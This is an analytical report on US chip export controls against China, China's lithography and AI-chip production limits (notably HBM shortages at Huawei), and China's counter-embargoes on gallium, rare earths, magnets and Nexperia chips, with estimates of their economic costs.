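China now makes many of its own machines for etching chips and depositing material on them. It began producing modern DUV lithography machines only in 2026, and its EUV machine is still a prototype. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about a third of Huawei's chips use foreign memory.

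China's chip industry is the best current test of how a country copes with a chokepoint embargo on chips, but the embargo is only partial. Chinese companies can still buy many foreign chipmaking machines. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

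### How the controls have changed

The United States had kept China from buying EUV machines even before it imposed much broader export controls in October 2022. It has tightened and loosened those controls several times since.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, and restricted tools and services for advanced fabs | Tighter |
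| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limit | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, then dropped it in May | None, because it never enforced the rule |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
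| July 2025 | Agreed to let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The loosening of export controls has mostly applied to finished chips, not the tools used to make them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in any single year until 2028 or 2029.

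Nvidia still needs a US licence to sell advanced chips to any company based in China. The US government is willing to grant one for the H200, but when it announced that decision, it declined to allow a Chinese version of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The official in charge of export controls has since pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

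The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Previously, these companies could legally rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy. The limit reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out at about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The limit does not apply to the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

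The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

### Which tools can China make?

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in etching and deposition, and Chinese fabs can now buy many of these machines from domestic companies such as AMEC and Naura. James reports that Chinese toolmakers sell more of them than the American company KLA, but KLA is easy to outsell here because it earns most of its money from inspection machines. The market leaders in etching and deposition are Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

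Huawei set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, both to use in its fabs and to take apart, and SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion.

China is much further behind in lithography. The most useful DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun producing them. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year.

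Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and combined engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's established lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. Its first customers are the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna had delivered its first five lithography machines by the end of July, and fabs were testing them at the 28-nanometre node.

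Reuters' source expected the machines to need more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts made a similar point. A fab needs a machine that aligns each layer accurately, works quickly and stays reliable over thousands of wafers, and a handful of early deliveries can't show that these machines do all three.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The five machines in the news from Shanghai are still in testing, so they do not yet disprove that forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for it in July. If annual output reached 20 in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would pass ASML's 130 in 2030. That would prove the forecast too pessimistic, provided that the machines were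 reliable enough for fabs to use.

A domestic lithography machine would still need foreign chemicals. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

### How close is a Chinese EUV machine?

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026.

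In a separate project, Langdao Silex, a two-year-old start-up with roots in a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, it produces just over 15 watts, and 90 percent of its components are Chinese. The company expects to need another three to five years to turn it into a commercial product.

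*ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's strongest commercial source produces 600 watts and that the company has tested one of 1,000 watts. Printing a pattern takes a certain amount of light, so a 15-watt source needs about 40 times as long for each exposure as a 600-watt one. A fab could use a machine with such a weak source for research but could not make chips economically with it. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that keeping the source stable over long periods is also a major challenge.

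Even with a stronger light source, China would still need mirrors, precise moving stages and the ability to make all the parts work together. Gilli and colleagues consider this last task the hardest.

Experts interviewed for the Korea Herald doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, who suspects that announcements like Langdao Silex's are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-backed projects also need to show results to keep their funding. Both motives for publicising the prototypes are plausible, but they are little evidence of how good the prototypes are.

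Epoch AI is less pessimistic about the date but also doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference before 2030. It therefore assumes that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, won't be able to make chips denser than the 5-nanometre class this decade.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines partly because the features on these chips are much larger than 7 nanometres. The finest wires and the gaps between them are each about 20 nanometres wide. An immersion DUV machine can print lines and gaps of about 38 nanometres in a single exposure, while a standard EUV machine can print them at about 13.

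The simplest way around this limit is to print every second line, then print the lines in between with another photomask. But if the second exposure is a few nanometres out of place, each wire ends up too close to a neighbour, which can slow or ruin the chip.

Another method avoids most of this alignment problem. The fab prints widely spaced lines, covers them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except along the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating the process produces four. The fab still needs more exposures to cut the walls to the right length, but much of the work moves from lithography to deposition and etching. That suits China, because deposition and etching machines are the chipmaking tools it makes best.

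A 7-nanometre process can take 34 patterning steps with DUV, while it takes nine with EUV. Every extra step is another chance to damage the chip. If each step ruined 1 percent of the chips, 71 percent would survive the process with DUV and 91 percent with EUV.

The extra steps also take time. SMIC doesn't publish how long its wafers spend in the fab, but chipmakers often need about a day for each patterning step. At that pace, 25 more steps would add over three weeks. Engineers would wait longer to find out whether a change had improved the yield, so they would learn more slowly. SMIC also needs more lithography machines to produce the same number of wafers.

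Low yields are a particular problem for AI chips because the dies are large. If defects are scattered evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is:

Yield = e^(−DA)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre, and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of these processors work, D is about 0.0026. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies.

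| Die | Area in square millimetres | Share without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950, Huawei's AI chip for 2026 | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025 | about 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest possible die | 800 | 12% |

Actual yields can be higher, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the table shows why Huawei might choose a smaller die for the 950 than for the 910C, as Epoch AI suggests. TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC. The smaller die doubles the share of silicon that works but reduces each chip's computing power. McGuire saw the 950's lower power compared with the 910C as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling.

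SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser.

SMIC has expanded despite low yields. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 by the end of 2027. They thought 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, and that SMIC would no longer be the main limit on Huawei's output. Many of these wafers go through ASML's older immersion machines, which Chinese companies can still buy. Patel and colleagues point out that these machines can make 7-nanometre chips if the manufacturer accepts low speed and yield.

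### Why memory became the limit

Huawei's bigger problem in 2026 is a shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues noticed that during trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for better access to lithography machines or TSMC. They expected CXMT to supply about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Without smuggled HBM, Huawei's output would therefore fall below its 2025 level of 805,000 chips.

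They considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for running leading AI models at scale, but Huawei has used one anyway. To answer a question, a model first reads the whole prompt and then writes the answer piece by piece. Reading takes a lot of calculation for each byte of data, so it can tolerate slow memory, but writing can't. Huawei built one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, for reading and probably gave it memory similar to that in phones and laptops. It kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing.

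Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Huawei partly replaced a missing input by redesigning the chip, but this lowered its quality. Data moves between the 950PR and its memory at only half the speed it does in the older 910C.

### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI reached its 2026 estimate by working out how many chips each source of memory could support, then converting those chips into H100-equivalents. The last column of the table uses the same conversion to break the total down by chip.

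| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stored or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent. The split between chips is uncertain, especially for smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. But the total number of chips matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

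Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make through 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also accounted for yields, a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and competition from other Chinese designers for the same memory. On these assumptions, Huawei's output stays around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then, Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents a year, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

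That figure is lower than what Huawei could make with all types of Chinese memory, because it leaves out the 950PR. Including it brings the 2026 total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Even these chips wouldn't be entirely Chinese-made, since SMIC and CXMT rely on foreign tools and materials.

McGuire's December 2025 estimates for CFR use a simpler method. McGuire takes the high end of published projections for the number of chips Huawei could make, doubles it for a more generous scenario, and multiplies by the performance of each chip. The next table compares these estimates with the others. Patel and colleagues did not give a percentage, so the table converts their chip counts using Epoch AI's figures.

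| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Memory included | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | CXMT's HBM only | About 1% |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | Not counted separately | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high | 2 million | Not counted separately | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All sources | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | CXMT and the smaller company XMC | About 0.5% |

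The estimates differ mainly in which memory they count. The estimate by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis is close to Epoch AI's when both count only Chinese HBM, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT. McGuire's median falls from under 3 percent in 2026 to 1 percent in 2027, even though Huawei's output doubles, because Nvidia's chips improve quickly.

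All of these percentages probably overstate how useful Huawei's chips are. They compare peak speeds, and Nvidia's more mature software lets its chips run closer to their peak. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better, though, when chips are compared by memory speed. By that measure, its output using only Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

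Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so the national total would be closer to 5 percent of Nvidia's. Other companies also sell chips outside China, so China's output would be a smaller percentage of the foreign total.

### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

McGuire thinks the controls have worked, and so do Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. McGuire found that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in 2025, and projected that they would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

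On the other hand, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often argued that the controls pushed China to replace foreign suppliers sooner, although Nvidia would gain from selling more chips in China. Aishengna was founded ten months after the controls of October 2022. Chinese AI companies now have a strong reason to make their programs work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI thinks their experience could help Huawei improve its software. China's state chip investment fund began a new round in 2024 and then put $2 billion into CXMT.

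This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because China set up the first such fund in 2014 and its lithography companies were working on immersion machines long before 2022. Ahn recalls China announcing a similar machine several years ago but has not yet heard of it reaching mass production. Without the controls, China would probably have kept pursuing self-sufficiency, but its chipmakers would have had less reason to buy inferior domestic tools.

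Export controls have almost certainly reduced the number of AI chips that Chinese companies own, but they have probably also brought forward the day when those companies no longer depend on imported immersion machines from ASML. Restricting a good early may therefore give a government an advantage now but make a wider embargo less damaging later.

The gap in computing power looks likely to last until at least 2030. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic scenario in which Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold in four years. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, no more than 18 percent of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

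However, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM is growing faster than Nvidia's total output. Epoch AI expects the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's to fall from about 200 in 2026 to 100 in 2028. If the ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in the early 2040s. Few trends in the chip industry continue unchanged for that long, so this only indicates how large the gap is.

### What would happen in a complete cut-off?

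On either view, a complete cut-off would hurt Chinese production at first. Fabs would lose almost all their supply of immersion photoresist, and their stocks would last a year at most. They could no longer buy new ASML machines or get ASML's help with the ones they have. CXMT would lose access to the Japanese tools it uses to make the vertical wiring in HBM.

If the controls have opened a lasting gap, China would have great difficulty recovering under a complete embargo, because its output of AI chips has grown only with imports of most of what it needed. Huawei would also lose LogicFolding, its main alternative to EUV, which stacks two layers of transistors to increase density without printing finer patterns. Huawei says that a phone chip made this way in 2026 has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre, and it plans to use the technique in AI chips from 2030. But the best machines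 for bonding the layers come from Austria and the Netherlands, and China can still buy them because American controls do not cover them.

If the controls mainly sped up China's replacement of foreign technology, a complete cut-off would reduce production at first, but production would then grow faster than under partial controls. A fab that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to struggle with a worse Chinese one. After a complete cut-off, every Chinese fab would have to use domestic tools, which would give Chinese toolmakers the money and production experience they lack today.

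AI chips alone might not require many lithography machines. If a Chinese immersion machine exposed 100 wafers an hour, less than half the speed of ASML's, and ran for 12 hours a day, it would make 36,000 exposures a month. That is enough for about 1,060 wafers with 34 exposures each. At that rate, the 20 machines that Aishengna plans to build in 2027 could process about 21,000 wafers a month, slightly more than Patel and colleagues thought Huawei needed for millions of Ascend dies.

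The calculation assumes that the machines are accurate enough for 7-nanometre chips, but fabs have so far tested them only at 28 nanometres. It also assumes that CXMT, which needs lithography machines for its memory chips, gets none of the 20 machines. But the calculation suggests that a country could keep making a modest number of AI chips with a small lithography industry, as long as it also had the photoresist and memory. To double its chip output every year, it would have to double its number of working lithography machines every year, unless it got more chips from each one.

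## What happened when China restricted minerals, magnets and basic chips?

Since 2023 China has imposed its own chokepoint embargoes, restricting exports of several metals, graphite and rare-earth magnets. In October 2025 it also stopped a Dutch company from shipping cheap chips out of its Chinese factory. Some car plants closed for days or weeks, and the United States dropped or suspended several trade measures to restart deliveries. None of these cut-offs was both complete and long, so they are better evidence about the first months of an embargo than about later years.

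### Licences, bans and truces

China announced its first licence requirement in July 2023, nine months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. It covered gallium and germanium, a metal used in optical fibres and infrared lenses. *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the move as largely a warning, meant to show that China could hurt American supply chains without much harm to the world economy. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition.

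China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry, had the widest effects. In April 2025, shortly after the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures, so the requirement also covered magnets containing them.

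In October 2025 China announced rules for five more rare earths and, for the first time, for goods made abroad. A German company that made a magnet with Chinese dysprosium would have needed China's permission to export it, even if the Chinese material made up only 0.1 percent of the magnet's value. China planned to review each sale of rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or below. It also restricted refining technology and barred Chinese specialists from helping foreign projects without approval.

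| From | What China restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence | In force |
| December 2023 | High-grade graphite, by licence | In force |
| September 2024 | Antimony, by licence | In force |
| December 2024 | All sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Sales to American military users of anything with a military use | In force |
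| February 2025 | Tungsten, indium and three other metals, by licence | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them, by licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, refining technology, and foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Heavy rare earths and other goods with military uses, to Japan | In force |

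After Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended the October 2025 rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for one year. On 9 November 2026, while the two governments negotiated a longer deal, China extended the suspension of the October rules by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a similar extension for the ban. But an American company still needs a Chinese licence to import dysprosium or terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

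### What happened to prices and deliveries

Prices rose much more outside China than inside, because metal that exporters could not ship stayed on the Chinese market. Between July and October 2023, the price of gallium rose by 18 percent in China and 68 percent globally, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). Yttrium is one of the seven rare earths that have needed an export licence since April 2025. Its price in Europe rose by as much as 4,400 percent that year, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026).

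Yttrium coatings protect jet engines from heat and the chambers of etching machines from reactive gases. China exported 333 tonnes of yttrium to the United States in the eight months before it began requiring export licences and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Aerospace companies rationed their supplies and warned that they might have to pause production of some goods.

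Magnet deliveries also fell sharply, but briefly. In May 2025 China's magnet exports were about 70 percent lower than a year earlier, and the drop included ordinary magnets that needed no licence. Carmakers ran short quickly because they keep few parts in stock. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan for more than a week.

Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026) reports that China's total magnet exports then recovered to a record level in the first half of 2026, but sales to the United States did not. Those sales were 22 percent lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. In August 2026 the United States received 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's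 *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Deliveries of magnets to Japan fell by 17 percent that month and deliveries of unwrought tungsten by 95 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

China could therefore restrict sales to one customer while selling more to others, and doing so cost it little. In the first half of 2026, its exports of rare-earth ore and metals fell by 6.4 percent in weight but rose by 61 percent in value, to $308 million, according to *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026). The average price per tonne rose by 72 percent, though a shift towards more expensive elements may explain part of the rise.

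Some restricted goods still reached the United States through other countries. Reuters reported that American companies imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, during the ban on antimony. That was almost as much as in the previous three years combined, and neither country mines much antimony.

Magnets can also arrive inside finished products. The United States imported about 450,000 electric cars in 2025, mostly from countries that buy their magnets from China. Each motor contains one to two kilograms of magnet, so at one motor per car, these imports contained roughly 450 to 900 tonnes, equal to one or two months of direct magnet imports. Germany similarly coped with its gas shortage by importing products that other countries had made with gas. China's October 2025 rules could have stopped some magnets from reaching the United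 States this way, because they applied to foreign manufacturers.

### How much would a complete cut-off cost?

The US Geological Survey has tried to estimate what the American economy would lose. Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, started by working out how far the price would rise if China stopped all exports for a year. For gallium, their formula is:

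s = p^0.40 − p^(−0.53)

Here s is the share of the supply outside China that disappears at first, after companies and governments have used their spare stocks, and p is the new price divided by the old one. The exponents are estimates of how strongly producers and buyers respond to price. If 86 percent of the supply disappears, the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level. At that price, buyers want 60 percent as much gallium as they used before. The surviving supply covers 14 percentage points of that, and extra production outside China covers the other 46.

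Nassar and colleagues then used an input-output table of 405 American industries to find the smallest change in production that the available gallium would allow. They assumed that only part of the semiconductor industry uses gallium, so a shortage would not stop all chipmaking. They estimated the total loss at $3.1 billion, or 0.013 percent of GDP, with a range from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Only 6 percent of the loss came from paying more for gallium, and the rest came from goods that companies could no longer make. Losing germanium as well would add only $0.4 billion, because other countries produce more of it and hold larger stocks.

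*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar et al., 2025) applied a revised method to 84 minerals. The table gives some of its estimates for a year without Chinese sales to the United States.

| Mineral | Loss of US GDP | Industry with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Samarium | $4.5 billion | Missiles and spacecraft |
| Lutetium | $2.1 billion | Oil refining |
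| Terbium | $1.8 billion | Lamps |
| Dysprosium | $1.6 billion | Audio and video equipment |
| Gallium | $1.4 billion | Semiconductors |
| Germanium | $0.8 billion | Semiconductors |
| Tungsten | $0.5 billion | Cutting tools |
| Yttrium | $0.3 billion | Lamps |

The gallium estimate is less than half the earlier one, partly because the earlier study assumed that China would stop selling to every country. It is also hard to predict which industries a shortage will hurt. In the model, most of the yttrium loss comes from lamps, but in 2026 the aerospace industry was the one complaining of shortages.

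Each estimate covers the loss of one mineral, and Nassar and colleagues warn against adding them together to predict the effect of losing several at once. Bogmans and colleagues modelled a country losing 80 percent of its supply of all rare earths and magnets at the same time. Within a year, this would reduce GDP by 1.5 percent in the United States, 1.2 percent in Germany and 1.8 percent in Japan. The American loss would be about $450 billion, a hundred times the Survey's estimate for samarium. American car production would fall by 9 percent.

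That result depends heavily on the assumption that manufacturers can barely replace rare earths with other inputs. Bogmans and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 0.015. With the higher elasticities they consider realistic after five years or more, the average loss falls to 0.006 percent of GDP. We can't tell from the 2025 shortage how quickly manufacturers would adapt, because it lasted only a few months and they could draw on their stocks. Five years would in any case be a long wait for a country growing explosively, since an economy that doubled every year would otherwise grow 32-fold in that time.

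Some much larger figures in the news measure the value of production that could be affected, not actual losses. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Has $1.2 Trillion Rare Earths Leverage Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) puts the American industries that use rare earths at $1.2 trillion, or 4 percent of GDP. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the October 2025 rules could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, according to the trade publication Enlit. Losses would reach these totals only if every affected factory found no substitute and stopped production.

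### Why refining is the chokepoint

China's share of the mining of light rare earths, such as the neodymium in most strong magnets, fell from 97 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2024, according to Bogmans and colleagues. But China still separates 88 percent of them into pure oxides and refines 93 percent of the metal. For heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium, it has at least 95 percent of each of these stages, and 98 percent of mining if ore from Myanmar counts as Chinese.

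An ore contains many rare earths mixed together, and no single reaction separates them. A refinery dissolves the material in acid and mixes the solution with an oily solvent. One element moves into the solvent slightly more readily than its neighbour, so the refinery must repeat the step many times. If each step changed the ratio of two elements by a factor of 1.5, an even mixture would need about 17 steps to reach 99.9 percent purity. Separating all the elements without wasting much takes hundreds of steps.

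Separating rare earths uses a lot of energy and causes heavy pollution. A new plant needs billions of dollars, years of permitting and skills that few people outside China have. A country with its own ore can therefore still depend on China to refine it. Until 2025, the only large American rare-earth mine, Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its ore concentrate to China for refining.

Low prices also discourage new mineral refineries. China does not require an export licence for lanthanum, which oil refineries use to make petrol. Yet the United States buys nearly two-thirds of China's lanthanum oxide exports, a dependence that the Center on Global Energy Policy attributes to the price. The oxide sold for about $1 a kilogram in 2025, too little to cover the cost of separating it in most other countries.

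Magnets are easier to make, and established manufacturers operate in Japan, Europe and the United States. Yet China's share of world magnet production has risen from about half to almost 95 percent in two decades, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Building more magnet factories elsewhere does not end the dependence on China, because they also need refined metal.

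### Why gallium and germanium are hard to expand

Companies mine gallium only as a byproduct and recover most of it from the liquid that alumina refineries use to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Germanium comes mainly from zinc smelter waste and coal ash.

Even at $1,000 a kilogram, the 638 tonnes of gallium the world produced in 2022 would have been worth about $640 million, roughly 1 percent of the value of the world's alumina. No company would build an alumina refinery to sell more gallium, even in a shortage. An existing refinery can add equipment to extract it, but the market is so small that one or two large plants could push the price too low for them to make a profit. China, which produces 98 percent of the world's new gallium, could also push the price that low by selling more.

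The limit is therefore mostly economic. Refineries and smelters currently discard most of the gallium and germanium in their ore, so output could rise a lot without more bauxite or zinc. According to the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West*, the G7 countries' potential capacity is significant compared with demand, but governments would have to support production. So a gallium embargo is less threatening to a country with its own alumina industry and a government willing to pay.

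### New plants outside China

Several plants have opened or are under development. The capacities in the table are the companies' own targets.

| Plant | Product | Tonnes a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Heavy rare-earth oxides | Up to 1,500 of mixed material to separate | First dysprosium in May 2025 |
| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | Magnets | 2,000 at first | Opened in September 2025 |
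| Carester, France | Dysprosium and terbium oxides | 600 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Iluka, Australia | Rare-earth oxides | 17,500 | Planned for 2027 |
| MP Materials, Texas | Magnets | 10,000 from two sites | Second site planned for 2028 |
| Vulcan Elements, North Carolina | Magnets | 10,000 | Government loan announced in 2025 |
| Alcoa, Western Australia | Gallium | 100 | Government funding announced in 2025 |

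The gallium plant alone could replace nearly two-thirds of China's net exports, which were only 159 tonnes in 2022.

The two American magnet projects are also large compared with present imports. China shipped about 22,600 tonnes of separate magnets to the United States between January 2023 and April 2026, or 6,800 tonnes a year. MP Materials and Vulcan together plan to make almost three times that, about 20,000 tonnes a year. If a robot needed two kilograms of magnet, that would be enough for ten million robots a year. If each robot replaced about four employees, as Binder assumes, one year's robots could do the work of 40 million people. Magnets might therefore not limit the start of an industrial explosion, if both plants reached full output and none of their magnets went into cars or wind turbines.

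However, rare earths make up about 30 percent of a neodymium magnet's weight, so the two companies would need around 6,000 tonnes of refined metal a year. The United States produced 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals in total in 2025, according to CSIS, and only some of that is suitable for magnets. This was the country's highest output in decades, but it covered just a third of consumption. If demand for magnets doubled every year, even 20,000 tonnes of magnets a year would be too little within two years.

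Chinese heavy rare earths will probably take longest to replace. CSIS expects the government's purchasing agreements to meet much of the American military's needs by the end of the decade, but doubts that other industries will get enough. The Defense Department's suppliers will be barred from using any Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027, a deadline CSIS thinks may not be feasible.

### How cheap chips stopped car factories

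Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, that makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each. The dispute over it began on 30 September 2025, when the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A day earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms already under them, such as Wingtech.

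On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but it sent about 70 percent of its chips to a factory in Dongguan, China, for packaging and testing. In late October its Dutch management stopped sending wafers there, saying that the factory had not paid for them, which left the factory without European wafers and the European plants without their main packaging site.

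A modern car contains hundreds of these chips. Other companies make similar ones, but carmakers normally test a new part for months before using it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada, and the German supplier Bosch cut working hours. Honda expected to lose about 110,000 vehicles to the shortage.

China began to grant exemptions in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. These steps didn't fully restore production, because the European and Chinese parts of the company still refused to cooperate. Honda had to interrupt production again in Japan and China around the end of the year.

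Nexperia's chips could all be made without EUV lithography or even a modern fab. They ran short because the company had put most of its packaging in one place and its customers had not approved alternatives. A list of advanced technologies would not include a chokepoint like this. Robots and AI servers also need simple chips to control power, so a country preparing for an embargo would have to check thousands of cheap parts as well as its processors. These parts are usually small, though, so a year's supply costs little to store.

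### Did the restrictions work?

China won concessions from the United States. After China began requiring export licences in April 2025, the United States quickly negotiated a 90-day truce to restart deliveries. In late May it stopped sales of chip-design software to China, but allowed them again in July as part of a deal on rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, linked the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China to the agreement on magnets. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year the ownership rule that had affected Nexperia.

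CSIS concludes that the United States has repeatedly held back from using its own economic weapons because it needed to negotiate over rare earths. The United States also made concessions because both countries wanted relief from tariffs. Those concessions left the most important export controls in place, including those on high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines.

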